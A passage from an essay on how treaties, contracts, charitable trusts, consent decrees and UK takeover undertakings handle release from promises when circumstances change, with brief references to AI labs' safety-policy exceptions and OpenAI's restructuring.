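The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, found no proof that Geneva's low duties were the reason for the zones. France's own conduct also counted against it. Eleven years after the Swiss reform, France had voluntarily created a much larger free zone, which it kept for more than sixty years. In 1919 its embassy in Berne had acknowledged that France still had to respect the older, smaller zones. Because the claim failed on the facts, the Court did not decide whether or how changed circumstances could end a treaty. By six votes to five, it ordered France to move back its customs posts by 1 January 1934.

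France still benefited from having acted first. When the two governments agreed in 1924 to go to court, they also promised not to change the situation at the frontier before the ruling. This kept the customs posts where France had already moved them, although such a standstill usually protects the promisee. Switzerland won, but the deadline for restoring the zones came more than ten years after it had lost them.

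Britain tried to avoid that problem when it negotiated with Iceland over fishing. In 1961 it accepted Iceland's exclusive rights up to 12 miles from the coast, and in return Iceland promised to give six months' notice of any further extension and to let either side refer a dispute to the International Court of Justice. The notice period was a compromise. In December 1960 British negotiators had asked that no new limit apply to British boats until the Court had ruled, which Iceland's foreign minister called the most difficult part of the problem. The judges later assumed that both sides thought six months was long enough to negotiate a settlement or bring a case, and to ask the Court whether the new limit should apply to British boats in the meantime.

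Iceland gave a full year's notice of a 50-mile limit, so the dispute was over whether it still had to answer to the International Court of Justice, not over timing. In February 1972 its parliament resolved that "owing to changed circumstances" the 1961 agreement was "no longer applicable", and when Britain sued in April, Iceland refused to appear. It pointed to the growing pressure of modern fleets on its fish stocks. According to the Court's summary of the case, Iceland also argued that it had accepted the court clause in return for a 12-mile limit, and that it no longer gained anything from this exchange because states now generally recognised such limits.

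The International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to one that it could hear the case. It left for a later stage the question of whether the fleets had fundamentally changed conditions at sea. It reasoned that even if they had, Iceland's promise to let the Court settle this kind of dispute remained "precisely what it was" in 1961. Iceland had also already enjoyed the benefits of the agreement, including British recognition of its 12-mile limit. If the Court had accepted Iceland's argument, a party could escape a court's jurisdiction simply by claiming that circumstances had changed, even where the court was there to decide that claim.

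Britain argued for a broader principle, that changed circumstances never permit an "unchallengeable unilateral denunciation" and give a state only a right to call for termination and to submit any dispute to a body with power to decide it. The Court did not need to adopt that principle, because the 1961 agreement already supplied what it called the "procedural complement" to the doctrine. The ruling is therefore strong authority for holding states to a clause that sends disputes to a court, but it gives only weak support to the idea that every state claiming changed circumstances must submit its claim to adjudication.

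The International Court of Justice ordered interim measures in August 1972, and the case went on without Iceland. In its judgment on the merits, *Fisheries Jurisdiction* (1974), the Court held that Iceland could not unilaterally exclude British boats from the waters between 12 and 50 miles offshore. Iceland's absence did not prevent a ruling, but it left the judges without the evidence and arguments its lawyers might have supplied.

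### Hungary's six days' notice

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary later suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work. Czechoslovakia responded with a plan, known as Variant C, to divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary declared that the treaty would end on 25 May. One of its five grounds was a fundamental change of circumstances, which included the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new knowledge about environmental damage.

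The two governments had come close to finding a neutral reviewer a month earlier. The Commission of the European Communities had offered to chair a committee of independent experts, provided that neither side did anything to prejudice the committee's work. Both governments agreed that outsiders could help, but Czechoslovakia would not stop building during the review, and Hungary insisted on a halt because it thought that continued construction would prejudge the result.

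Hungary and Slovakia brought the dispute to the International Court of Justice by special agreement, and the judges assessed each alleged change themselves. They found that the political situation in 1977 was relevant to a treaty about energy, floods and navigation, but was not an essential basis of the parties' consent. The project might have become less profitable, but not by enough to transform the obligations. New environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and the treaty contained articles that let the parties adjust their plans to it. Hungary could have used those articles to seek an amendment, but it had claimed a release instead.

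The Court also considered the short notice Hungary gave. The Vienna Convention did not apply directly, because both states ratified it after concluding the 1977 treaty. But the Court noted that both sides accepted that Articles 65 to 67 "at least generally reflect customary international law", the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice. These articles contain procedural principles based on a duty of good faith. The length of notice depends on the case, and the parties should in principle settle it by consultation and negotiation.

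Six days left little time for that. However, the Court did not hold that the short notice alone made the termination ineffective. It called the termination premature because Hungary also relied on a breach by Czechoslovakia that had not yet occurred. Building Variant C was lawful, and Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river in October 1992. Hungary's own earlier failure to perform had further weakened its right to end the treaty. The Court concluded that the notice had no legal effect on the treaty, which was still in force more than five years later.

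Czechoslovakia had also misjudged its rights. It had taken between 80 and 90 per cent of the Danube's water at that point on the river before returning it to the main riverbed. Slovakia argued that this could count as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act permitted in response to another state's wrong. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had acted wrongfully first, but found the response disproportionate. A promisee that enforces its own view of a disputed release can therefore end up in breach as well. The breaches by both sides did not cancel the treaty, and the two states still had to negotiate how to carry out the judgment.

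### A lighter standard of review in *Racke*

The European Community had agreed in 1980 to give Yugoslav goods preferential access to its market, and either side could end the agreement on six months' notice. On 11 November 1991, with Yugoslavia at war, the Community's Council suspended the agreement with immediate effect. Two weeks later it also decided to end the agreement under the notice clause. A. Racke, a German company that had imported wine from Kosovo, objected when the customs office demanded the full duty. The dispute reached Germany's Federal Finance Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Communities whether the suspension was valid.

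The Court took a generous approach to standing by allowing the company to rely on the international rules about changed circumstances, even though the company was not a party to the agreement. But the judges then asked only whether the Council had made "manifest errors of assessment", because, they said, the rules were complex and some of their concepts were imprecise. Governments had worried about this imprecision in the 1960s, and the Court now treated it as a reason to defer to the promisor.

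The standard of review may have determined the outcome. The Federal Finance Court accepted that the war was a fundamental change, but doubted that it had radically altered the obligations under an essentially economic agreement. The Court of Justice of the European Communities needed only to find that the Council's contrary view was not manifestly wrong. It also reasoned that peace had been essential to the cooperation the agreement was meant to promote, and that there was little point in encouraging trade with a country that was breaking up. The Community might well have won under closer review too, but the Court did not decide that question.

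The judges in *Racke* had no obvious personal stake in a wine importer's customs bill, but they sat on the promisor's own court, and Yugoslavia was not a party to the case. They reviewed the Council's decision after it had been made. This was a stronger check than self-certification, because the Council had to defend its reasons and could have lost. It was much weaker than the review Hungary and Slovakia received from the International Court of Justice, where both states argued their case and the judges decided the matter afresh.

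### Whether the procedure binds states outside the Convention

The Community had also suspended the agreement without formal notice or a waiting period. In October 1991 it had publicly warned that it would end the agreement if the parties to the war broke a ceasefire. The Court of Justice of the European Communities thought that these warnings might not satisfy Article 65, but held that the article's specific procedural requirements were not part of customary law and so did not bind the Community, which was not a party to the Convention.

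This ruling is hard to reconcile with the Hungarian case if the 1997 judgment is read as making every detail of Articles 65 to 67 customary law. The two are easier to reconcile if custom includes only the general duty to give notice and consult in good faith, while the three-month minimum and other details bind only parties to the Convention. The International Court of Justice referred to "certain procedural principles" and left the length of notice to the circumstances, which supports this narrower reading. Even on this reading, the Community's October warnings were threats to the warring parties and did little to invite the consultation that good faith seems to require.

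The distinction matters in practice because some states have not joined the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but has not ratified it, France has never joined, and Iceland joined only in September 2025. Even between members, the Convention does not directly govern treaties they concluded before joining. In these cases, a state that disputes a changed-circumstances claim can appeal to the general duty of good faith, but has no right under the Convention to start conciliation.

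## Contracts and self-judging clauses

A state that wrongly ends a treaty may never face a judge, but a company that wrongly abandons a contract can usually be sued without its consent. Most contract systems therefore rely on courts to review a promisor's excuse after it stops performing. If the court rejects the excuse, the refusal to perform was a wrongful repudiation, and the other side can treat the contract as over and claim damages for its losses.

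### A coal contract from excuse to judgment

In *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co.*, the American appeals judge Richard Posner (1986) reviewed a dispute over a coal contract. In 1978 Northern Indiana Public Service Company (NIPSCO), an electric utility, agreed to buy about 1.5 million tons of coal a year for 20 years from Carbon County Coal, which ran a mine in Wyoming. The price started at $24 a ton, and the contract set a minimum price and formulas that could raise it. By 1985 the price had reached $44, and NIPSCO could buy electricity from other utilities for less than it cost to generate its own from the coal. The state's utility regulator had ordered NIPSCO to look for cheaper electricity, so the company could not expect to recover the cost of the coal from its customers.

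In April 1984, a year before it sued, NIPSCO estimated that it would owe $300 million in damages if cancelling the contract proved to be a breach. It decided that year to stop taking coal and hired a large Chicago law firm. On 24 April 1985 it asked a federal court to declare that the regulator's orders had excused it, either permanently or for as long as the orders kept it from passing on the cost. It pleaded frustration and also relied on the contract's force majeure clause, which excused it when causes beyond its reasonable control, including government orders, "wholly or partly" prevented it from using the coal.

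Carbon County counterclaimed for breach within a month, and in June the trial judge issued a temporary injunction ordering NIPSCO to keep taking deliveries. While the injunction was in force, NIPSCO in effect needed the court's approval before it could stop, instead of having a court review its decision afterward. The trial began in late August and lasted six weeks. A party that claims an excuse normally has to prove it, and NIPSCO failed to do so. The jury awarded Carbon County $181 million. The judge then lifted the injunction, and the mine, which had no other customer, soon shut down.

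Posner upheld the award. He accepted that fuel costs had fallen steeply, but not that the fall excused NIPSCO. The company could still use the coal, and the regulator's orders only stopped it from making its customers pay for a bad forecast. An order to close a power plant because of a safety hazard would have been force majeure. But a fixed-price contract puts the risk of falling prices on the buyer, and Posner refused to shift that risk back to the seller by excusing NIPSCO.

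### What the threat of damages deters

Carbon County also wanted specific performance, a court order requiring NIPSCO to keep buying coal. Posner refused, and explained why with an example in which a ton of coal costs the mine $20 to produce, the contract price is $40, and the buyer can get coal elsewhere for $10. The buyer owes $20 in damages for each ton it refuses, because that is the profit the mine loses. The table adds a second case, in which coal elsewhere costs $30.

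| Buyer's total cost per ton | Coal elsewhere costs $10 | Coal elsewhere costs $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps performing | $40 | $40 |
| Leaves, and the court accepts its excuse | $10 | $30 |
| Leaves, and the court rejects its excuse | $30 | $50 |

With coal at $10 elsewhere, the buyer does better by leaving even if it is certain to lose in court. With coal at $30, it should leave only if it has a better than even chance of winning. In general, if leaving saves the promisor *S* and a failed excuse costs it *D* in damages, the promisor gains by leaving when its chance of winning is greater than 1 − *S*/*D*. Damages therefore give a promisor a reason to assess its excuse honestly when the promisee loses more than the promisor saves. When the promisor saves more, damages work like the exit fee in a trade agreement, except that a court sets the amount afterwards.

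Posner considered this a good result and called NIPSCO's decision to stop buying an "efficient breach". Oil prices had collapsed, and Carbon County's coal cost far more to dig up than it was worth. Nobody would have been better off if NIPSCO had kept buying, but it had to pay because the contract had put the risk of falling prices on it.

Damages make it expensive to break a contract, but they do little to punish a bad excuse. A promisor that has already decided to break its contract may as well plead changed circumstances. If the plea fails, it mostly owes what it would have owed anyway, plus the cost of arguing the plea. American courts usually make each side pay its own lawyers, so a weak excuse can be worth trying when a large sum is at stake. NIPSCO, for example, went ahead even though it had estimated that a failed excuse might cost it $300 million.

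### Asking a court to change the contract

The Indiana litigation could end in release or damages, but nobody asked the court to rewrite the price. French courts refused for more than a century to modify contracts when circumstances changed. In slides for the European Law Institute, Denis Philippe traces this refusal to a March 1876 ruling and says it ended with Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which the government introduced in 2016.

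Article 1195 of the French Civil Code applies when an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous for a party that had not accepted the risk. That party may ask the other to renegotiate but "must continue to perform" in the meantime (French Ministry of Justice translation). If the talks fail, the parties may agree to end the contract or jointly ask a court to adapt it. If they agree on neither within a reasonable time, either party alone may ask the court to revise the contract or end it, on a date and conditions the court sets.

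Article 1195 does not expressly require the promisor to keep performing after the talks fail. But the contract presumably still binds until the court changes it, so a promisor that stops early risks being in breach if the court picks a later date. NIPSCO would probably have failed under Article 1195 too, since it had accepted the risk of falling prices.

The French code assigns the decision differently for other kinds of trouble. Germany's version of the rule on changed circumstances is section 313 of its Civil Code.

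| Rule | What has gone wrong | Who decides | Performance in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Article 1195 | An unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous | The parties if they agree, otherwise a court | Continues during renegotiation |
| French Article 1218 | An outside event prevents performance | Nobody in advance; if the obstacle is permanent, the contract ends automatically | Stops while the obstacle lasts |
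| French Article 1226 | The other side has seriously failed to perform | The disappointed party, "at his own risk", with a court to hear any challenge | Ends when the other side receives the notice |
| German section 313 | The circumstances on which the parties based the contract have changed significantly | The parties if they agree on new terms, otherwise a court | No express rule |

Under section 313 of the German Civil Code, the disadvantaged party can demand an adaptation of the contract if holding it to the original terms would be unreasonable. If adaptation is impossible or would be unreasonable for one side, the disadvantaged party may withdraw from the contract or, in a long-running relationship, terminate it. It does this by its own declaration, and a court reviews the decision only if the other side disputes it. A party that stops performing before it has an agreement or a judgment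 risks breaching the contract.

Letting a court adapt a contract is useful when a change is real but does not justify a complete release, because the judge can divide the loss. It also gives the promisee a reason to negotiate, since refusing may lead to terms it likes even less. But the judge has to write terms the parties never agreed to, and the promisor has to keep performing while it waits.

### How a buyer proved a material adverse change

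Business contracts often define in advance what kind of change will release a party. Merger agreements usually let the buyer refuse to complete the purchase if the target company suffers a "material adverse effect" after signing. In April 2017 the German healthcare company Fresenius agreed on such terms to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $34 a share. Akorn's business then collapsed. In *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, Travis Laster (2018) had to decide whether the collapse had released Fresenius.

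The agreement defined a material adverse effect largely as something that "has a material adverse effect" on the business, then listed many exceptions. Lawyers often choose such vague wording because numerical thresholds are hard to negotiate and uncertainty encourages the parties to renegotiate rather than go to court. Fresenius could act on its own reading, but the final decision belonged to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where Laster was a judge.

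Fresenius first asked Akorn to explain the poor results, while continuing to work towards the merger. In October and November 2017 an anonymous whistleblower alleged serious failings in Akorn's product development and quality controls. Fresenius used its right of access under the agreement to investigate, and found pervasive problems with the integrity of Akorn's data. In April 2018 it wrote to Akorn explaining why it thought the conditions for the merger could not be met, and offered more time for investigation. Akorn declined, and on 22 April Fresenius gave notice that it was ending the agreement. Akorn sued to make Fresenius complete the purchase.

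Fresenius had to prove the facts behind its exit on the balance of probabilities. The parties prepared for trial in eleven weeks and put 1,892 exhibits into evidence, and sixteen witnesses testified in person over five days. To show that the decline in Akorn's business was a material adverse effect, Fresenius needed evidence on three points:

- **Size.** The court compared each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, so that seasonal swings would not distort the result. Akorn's revenue fell by 25% in 2017, and its operating income turned into a loss.
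- **Duration.** A buyer must show harm that will last for years rather than months. Akorn's earnings had grown every year from 2012 to 2016, but the decline had now lasted a full year. It came largely from new competitors and a lost contract, and Laster saw no reason to expect either problem to go away.
- **Cause.** Fresenius had accepted the risk of trouble across the whole industry unless it hit Akorn disproportionately. Laster found that Akorn's problems were mostly its own. Analysts had also cut their earnings forecasts for Akorn by more than 60%, compared with 11% to 15% for similar companies.

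Fresenius could not use its termination rights if it was in material breach, but Akorn had to prove the breach. Akorn argued that Fresenius simply regretted the deal, and Laster found "some evidence to support" that argument. Fresenius had followed an antitrust strategy that would have broken its promises, but it changed course after about a week, and Laster did not consider the breach material.

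Laster ruled for Fresenius on 1 October 2018. He found that the decline in Akorn's business allowed Fresenius to refuse to complete the purchase, but not, by itself, to terminate the agreement. Fresenius could terminate for two other reasons: Akorn had seriously misdescribed its compliance with drug regulations and had failed to run its business in the ordinary course. The Supreme Court of Delaware affirmed the judgment in *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG* (2018) on 7 December, less than eight months after the notice.

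Earlier buyers had been less successful. In a 2001 case, a meat producer's quarterly earnings had fallen 64%, but the court held the buyer to the deal because the industry was cyclical and the company had begun to recover. The buyer also offered no expert evidence of lasting damage. Laster thought the buyers in such cases "did not seem to believe their assertions". He treated Fresenius differently because it had investigated before it claimed release and because the trouble was specific to Akorn.

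Slack and Glasser (2018), in *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*, report that before Akorn the Court of Chancery had never upheld a buyer's exit because of a material adverse effect, and that many deal lawyers believed it never would. They expect the ruling to give buyers more leverage to renegotiate prices. That leverage is likely to help some buyers with weak claims too, because a seller may cut its price rather than risk a trial that could leave it with no deal.

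### Clauses that leave the judgment to the promisor

Some contracts go further and make the promisor's own judgment the test. Suppose the ferry company may stop sailing if it "reasonably determines" that the village no longer needs the boat. The company makes the decision, but a court will ask whether a sensible company with the same information could have reached it. The villagers might win by producing records of how often the bridge closes. If the company may instead stop "in its sole discretion", those records matter much less. The court will mainly ask whether the company honestly held its view and used its power for the purpose the parties intended.

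Good faith limits both clauses. Under either wording, the villagers would have a strong case if an internal email showed that the managers thought the village still needed the boat but stopped it to take a better offer from another island. Without such an email, the outcome may depend on the wording. A company that had to determine the matter reasonably can lose because its reasoning was poor. A company with sole discretion will usually lose only if the villagers can show dishonesty, an improper purpose or a wholly irrational decision. Courts differ on how much good faith limits a company when the contract plainly grants it sole discretion.

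In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the UK Supreme Court showed that this kind of review can overturn a party's decision. A ship's engineer had disappeared at sea. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, his own wilful act had caused his death, and BP concluded that he had killed himself. A majority of the judges set that opinion aside because BP had not asked whether its evidence was strong enough to support such a serious and unlikely finding. The judges had to decide only whether BP had reached its opinion properly, not how the engineer died.

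The French Civil Code similarly lets the parties to a framework contract agree that one of them will set the price. That party must give reasons for the price if the other objects, and a court may award damages or end the contract if the party abuses the power. More broadly, Article 1170, in the French Ministry of Justice's translation, strikes out any term that deprives a party's essential obligation of its substance. If a ferry company promised a daily crossing but kept complete freedom to cancel it, the cancellation term might be struck out, leaving the company bound to run the crossing.

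These limits matter because someone can take a contract to court, but often no one can do the same with the exceptions that AI labs write into their own safety policies.

### What the WTO panel reviewed and what it left to Russia

The security exception in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, long the most prominent self-judging clause in trade law, lets a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. One branch covers action in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a set of teaching materials, notes that no panel had interpreted the exception before a dispute between Ukraine and Russia.

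Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016 that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian road and rail freight through its territory. Russia had forced goods bound for Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic to detour through Belarus and had banned some of them from crossing at all. Russia replied that the WTO's security exception was entirely self-judging and that the panel had no jurisdiction. The United States, a third party, also argued that the panel could not adjudicate such a claim. The three panelists disagreed, writing in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) that the exception is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny". They divided the decision between the panel and the state invoking the exception.

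| Question | Who decided | Standard of review |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency in international relations? | The panel | It decided afresh |
| Did Russia take the measures during the emergency? | The panel | It decided afresh |
| What were Russia's essential security interests? | Russia | Good faith, with enough detail to show that the interests were genuine |
| Did the measures protect those interests? | Russia | The panel asked only whether the connection was implausible |
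| Were the measures necessary? | Russia | None |

The panel described a war or similar emergency as "a fundamental change of circumstances". It therefore decided for itself whether circumstances had changed, and left Russia most of the judgment about what the change justified. It found an emergency from 2014 onwards, based on UN General Assembly resolutions and the sanctions several countries had imposed on Russia. The dates of the measures showed that Russia had acted during that emergency.

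The panel also considered it irrelevant who was responsible for the emergency. This makes the exception more generous than Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which does not let a state rely on a change caused by its own breach. A promisor with a similar clause can therefore be released by an emergency it helped to create.

Russia disclosed little about its reasons. It described the emergency partly through a hypothetical about unrest in a neighboring country, and told the WTO panel that it did so because there was information it could not disclose. The panel called Russia's account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory", because the situation was so close to armed conflict that the interests at stake were fairly obvious. A state that relied on a milder crisis would have to explain its security interests in more detail. A government acting in good faith also could not escape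 its obligations by relabelling ordinary trade interests as security interests.

Ukraine argued that Russia was really retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 measures were direct responses to that agreement, but thought this was only part of the explanation, since the agreement was itself connected to the wider crisis. Russia won because its measures were not implausible as a way to protect its security. Under such a lenient standard, a promisor with mixed motives can succeed if one of those motives fits the clause.

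Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021), in *Separating the political from the economic*, argue that the ruling stops members from deciding unilaterally when the exception applies and gives later panels a way to review abuse. The panel's approach leaves very little to review when everyone can see that an emergency exists. It is more demanding when a government claims an emergency in peaceful conditions, because the panel decides for itself whether one exists.

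### What after-the-fact review needs

A court can review a claim of release only if someone has standing to sue. When Carbon County's mine closed, miners in Hanna, Wyoming, lost their jobs and local businesses shut. Posner held that none of these people had a legal interest in the contract, because they were neither parties to it nor its intended beneficiaries. If the mine's owners had accepted NIPSCO's excuse or settled cheaply, nobody in Hanna could have challenged the outcome. A claimant with standing must also sue in time, which mattered in the litigation over OpenAI's nonprofit promise.

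The loss must also be measurable. Carbon County could subtract the cost of mining its coal from the contract price and multiply by the tons NIPSCO still had to buy. A promise to limit a danger to the public has no market price, and the people it protects may be unable to prove any loss until they are harmed. If a court would award little or nothing, a promisor with a weak excuse can profit from breaking its promise even if doing so saves little. The promisor must be able to pay as well. The trial judge let NIPSCO appeal without a $181 million bond because the utility had a net worth of more than $1 billion. A promisor that could cause harm far beyond its assets has less reason to fear full damages because it could not pay them.

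Finally, the remedy must still be useful when the judgment comes. By the time of the appeal, Carbon County's lawyer had almost abandoned the request for specific performance because the mine had closed and could not reopen immediately. Money could still compensate the owners. Akorn got a ruling while the merger could still have gone ahead, but only because the court and both sides moved unusually fast. If the harm from stopping is irreversible, the claimant needs an injunction at the start, as Carbon County obtained in June 1985. To get one, it generally has to show that damages would come too late or be inadequate. It may also have to compensate the promisor if the injunction turns out to have been wrongly granted, a risk that a claimant with little money may be unable to take.

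## Charities, court orders and company undertakings: asking permission first

When circumstances change, the trustees of a charity, an official under a court order, and a company that has given a binding undertaking to a British regulator all have to ask for release and keep their promise while they wait for an answer. A party to a commercial contract can usually stop performing first and defend its excuse afterwards.

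### Why trustees cannot release themselves

Suppose a donor leaves money to pay the ferry fares of an island's schoolchildren, and a new bridge then puts the ferry out of business. Under American charity law, the trustees need a court to change the purpose before they can spend the money on a school bus, even if the change seems obvious to them. The doctrine that allows the change is called *cy pres*, Norman French for "as near as possible". The trustees traditionally have to show that the original purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable, and the court then chooses a new purpose close to the old one. Many states also allow a change when the original purpose has become wasteful.

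A related doctrine, deviation, covers terms about how to run the fund. If the donor had told the trustees to keep all the money in the ferry company's shares, the trustees could ask a court for permission to sell. They would need to show that, because of circumstances the donor did not anticipate, following the instruction would now hinder the fund's purpose.

The trustees usually apply to the court, but the state's attorney general can also apply, as can the donor in states that follow the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute. In every case the attorney general has a right to be heard, because nobody else can speak for all the people the gift is meant to help. The beneficiaries of a private trust can often agree to a change among themselves, but the beneficiaries of a charitable trust are the public or some shifting part of it, such as schoolchildren not yet born, and cannot consent. The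 attorney general may support the application, oppose it or negotiate over it, a role that two attorneys general later played in reviewing OpenAI's restructuring. Changing the terms of a trust normally requires a judge, even if the attorney general agrees to the change.

Trustees cannot release themselves from the terms of a gift because the money is not theirs and their powers come from those terms. A trustee who could rewrite the terms would have more power than the donor gave. Donors might also give less if they expected trustees to redirect the money after the donors died. Most trustees have no money of their own at stake, but a release would leave them freer to follow their own priorities.

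### The Buck Trust

Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left most of her estate to the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that made grants in five Bay Area counties, but told it to spend this money on the needy of Marin and other charitable purposes there. The main asset was oil company stock worth roughly $10 million. When Shell bought the company in 1979, the gift grew to more than $250 million. By the mid-1980s it was producing about $30 million a year for one of the richest counties in the United States.

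In January 1984 the foundation asked the Marin County Superior Court for permission to spend part of the income in the other four counties. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen such a fortune, and that a donor who chose a regional foundation would have wanted to share it. It also thought the money would do far more good in poorer places such as Oakland. California's attorney general and Marin County opposed the petition. Charities and residents from the other counties joined the case to support the change.

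The trial opened in February 1986 and lasted about six months. Before it ended, the foundation agreed to resign as trustee, but Judge Homer Thompson still ruled on its claim that August, in *Estate of Buck*, and rejected it. The gift had grown beyond what Buck was likely to have expected, but he found that her purpose was still not impracticable, because Marin had enough unmet needs to use the whole income. The foundation had argued that a purpose becomes impracticable when the same money would achieve much more elsewhere. Thompson refused to treat "ineffective philanthropy" as a ground for release, because trustees could then rewrite a gift whenever they thought they had a better use for it.

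The foundation may well have been right about where the money would do the most good. Its claim failed because circumstances had not changed enough, and its staff had no obvious personal interest in winning. If trustees could release themselves, the money would probably have begun to leave Marin in 1984, but the foundation had to keep spending it there for the two and a half years the case took. If the foundation was right about the needs, the strict test left poor people in the other four counties worse off, both during the case and after the ruling.

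The attorney general's opposition also shaped the case. The office represents the whole public, in Oakland as well as Marin, so it could have sided with the foundation. When a trustee and an attorney general both favor release, the judge has to rely on other parties, if there are any, for the evidence against it. Marin County would have supplied that evidence in this case, but most charitable gifts have no county government to defend them.

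The court transferred the trust to a new Marin Community Foundation. Staying within Buck's terms, it directed part of the income to projects that would be based in Marin but could benefit people anywhere, including an institute for research on ageing.

### The exception for small, old funds

A six-month trial would make no sense for a fund of a few thousand dollars. The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a model law from 2006 that almost every state has adopted, lets a charity release or change a restriction on such a fund without going to court. The charity must satisfy these conditions:

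- It determines that the restriction has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful.
- The fund is worth less than $25,000.
- More than 20 years have passed since the fund began.
- The charity notifies the attorney general and waits 60 days.
- It goes on using the money in a way consistent with the charitable purposes in the original gift.

The model act puts the figures in brackets so that each state can choose its own. California and New York both set the limit at $100,000.

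This is close to self-certified release, but the charity must apply the same test a court would. An attorney general who disagrees can take the charity to court. If the attorney general stays silent, the charity may go ahead, as a state may under the Vienna Convention.

The main argument for the exception is cost. A $20,000 fund that pays out 4% a year produces $800. If a court application costs $8,000 in legal fees, the charity would spend ten years of payouts asking whether it may change how it uses the fund. The size limit also caps the harm from a bad decision, and the age limit makes a bad decision less likely, because conditions have had 20 years to change. Under the same act, a living donor can simply release the restriction in writing, but the donor of an old fund is more likely to be dead.

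Still, the limit applies to each fund separately. A university with several hundred old scholarship funds could free a large amount of money one small fund at a time, and an attorney general who saw each notice separately might miss the total.

### *Rufo* and the duty to obey until a judge agrees

Court orders can also outlast the circumstances that produced them. In 1971 people awaiting trial in Boston's Charles Street Jail sued over its conditions, and two years later a federal court found them unconstitutional. In 1979 county officials agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a judge adopts as a court order. They promised to build a new jail with a single cell for each detainee. The number of detainees then rose, and in 1985 the court changed the decree to allow a bigger jail with more single cells.

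In July 1989, while the new building was still under construction, Sheriff Robert Rufo asked the court to let him put two men in each of 197 cells. He said the jail population had outgrown the plan again. The trial judge refused, relying on a 1932 ruling that required a party to show a "grievous wrong" caused by new and unforeseen conditions. The Supreme Court thought this test too strict, set out a more flexible one in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), and sent the case back to the trial judge.

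The party that wants the change has the burden of proof, and the judge proceeds in two steps:

1. The party must show a significant change in facts or law that warrants revising the decree. A change in the facts may be enough if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing it would harm the public interest.
2. If the party succeeds, the court considers whether the proposed modification is "suitably tailored" to the changed circumstances.

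Changes that the party expected when it agreed to the decree do not ordinarily justify modifying it. If officials foresaw a rising jail population and promised single cells anyway, they have to show that they made the promise in good faith and tried reasonably hard to keep it. But the change does not have to be completely unforeseeable. The majority noted that the plans behind the decree had assumed a falling population, but Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought the increase was foreseeable by 1985, when the officials had already obtained one modification because of it.

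The second step limits what a promisor gains by proving a change. A sheriff who shows that the jail is 50 places short does not gain the right to double up every cell. The Court told judges to give significant weight to local officials' views at this step, because the officials have to run the jail, but only after they have proved the change. A judge following *Rufo* therefore decides fairly strictly whether circumstances have changed and defers more on the details of the solution.

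In *Pasadena City Board of Education v. Spangler* (1976), the Supreme Court said that people under an injunction must obey it until a court modifies or reverses it, even if they have reasonable objections. A judge can punish disobedience as contempt with fines or jail, and showing later that the order was wrong is generally no defence. An organization that stops complying before a court releases it therefore risks more than a party to a contract would, because having good reasons for release will not excuse it.

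The Supreme Court ruled two and a half years after Rufo's request. The single-cell rule remained in force during that time, and officials argued that it made them send detainees to jails farther from their families and lawyers. Third parties therefore bore some of the burden of the delay.

### Takeover promises that cannot lapse for a "material change"

The Takeover Panel, which regulates company takeovers in Britain, requires a company to get approval before it is released from a promise, and controls which release conditions the company may write into that promise. Since January 2015, a company that makes or receives a takeover bid has been able to describe its plans for after the deal in either a "post-offer undertaking", which binds it for a stated period, or an "intention statement", which only has to be accurate and reasonable when it is made.

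SoftBank, a Japanese investor, chose to give binding undertakings when it bid for the British chip designer ARM in 2016. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2016), it promised to at least double ARM's British workforce within five years, employ more people abroad and keep the headquarters in Cambridge.

The Takeover Panel's *Post-Offer Undertakings and Intention Statements* (2014) would not let a company in SoftBank's position make its promise lapse on a "material change of circumstances". It also bars conditions that refer to directors' fiduciary duties or to unspecified events of force majeure. Any condition must be specific, easy to understand and open to objective assessment, and it must not depend on the company's own judgment.

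Many companies and advisers objected when the Panel consulted them. They wanted a general exception for events beyond a company's control, and warned that without one, companies would attach long lists of remote possibilities to every promise. The Panel partly gave way. A company may say that its undertaking will lapse if the Panel determines that an outside event has made compliance impossible. A fire or flood might qualify, but an event that only makes the promise harder to keep does not. A company can also name a financial trigger if it explains in detail how to calculate it. SoftBank, for example, could not have dropped its hiring promise on the grounds that the chip market had "deteriorated", but it might have been able to name a level of revenue below which the promise would end.

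Even when a condition seems to apply, the company must get the Takeover Panel's consent before it relies on it. One respondent proposed that companies act on their own view and let the Panel review the decision afterwards. The Panel rejected this because its powers work best before a breach. Once a company has broken its undertaking, the Panel may find it hard to get a court to reverse what the company has done. If the Panel does consent, the company normally has to announce what it is doing and explain why the condition applies.

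Under the Panel's rules, a company must not cause the event named in its condition, and if it does, the Panel will not normally let it rely on that event. This is similar to the treaty rule that a state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, but it is broader because it applies even if the company's conduct breaches nothing else.

The Panel can require an independent supervisor to check compliance, and it receives regular written reports from the company. The Takeover Panel (2017) required companies to publish these reports, at least once a year for longer undertakings, though it may let a company leave parts out. Sky and its buyer were still filing them in August 2023 for undertakings announced in May 2018 (Comcast, 2023). Regular reports make it harder for a company to quietly stop keeping its undertakings and explain itself only if someone notices.

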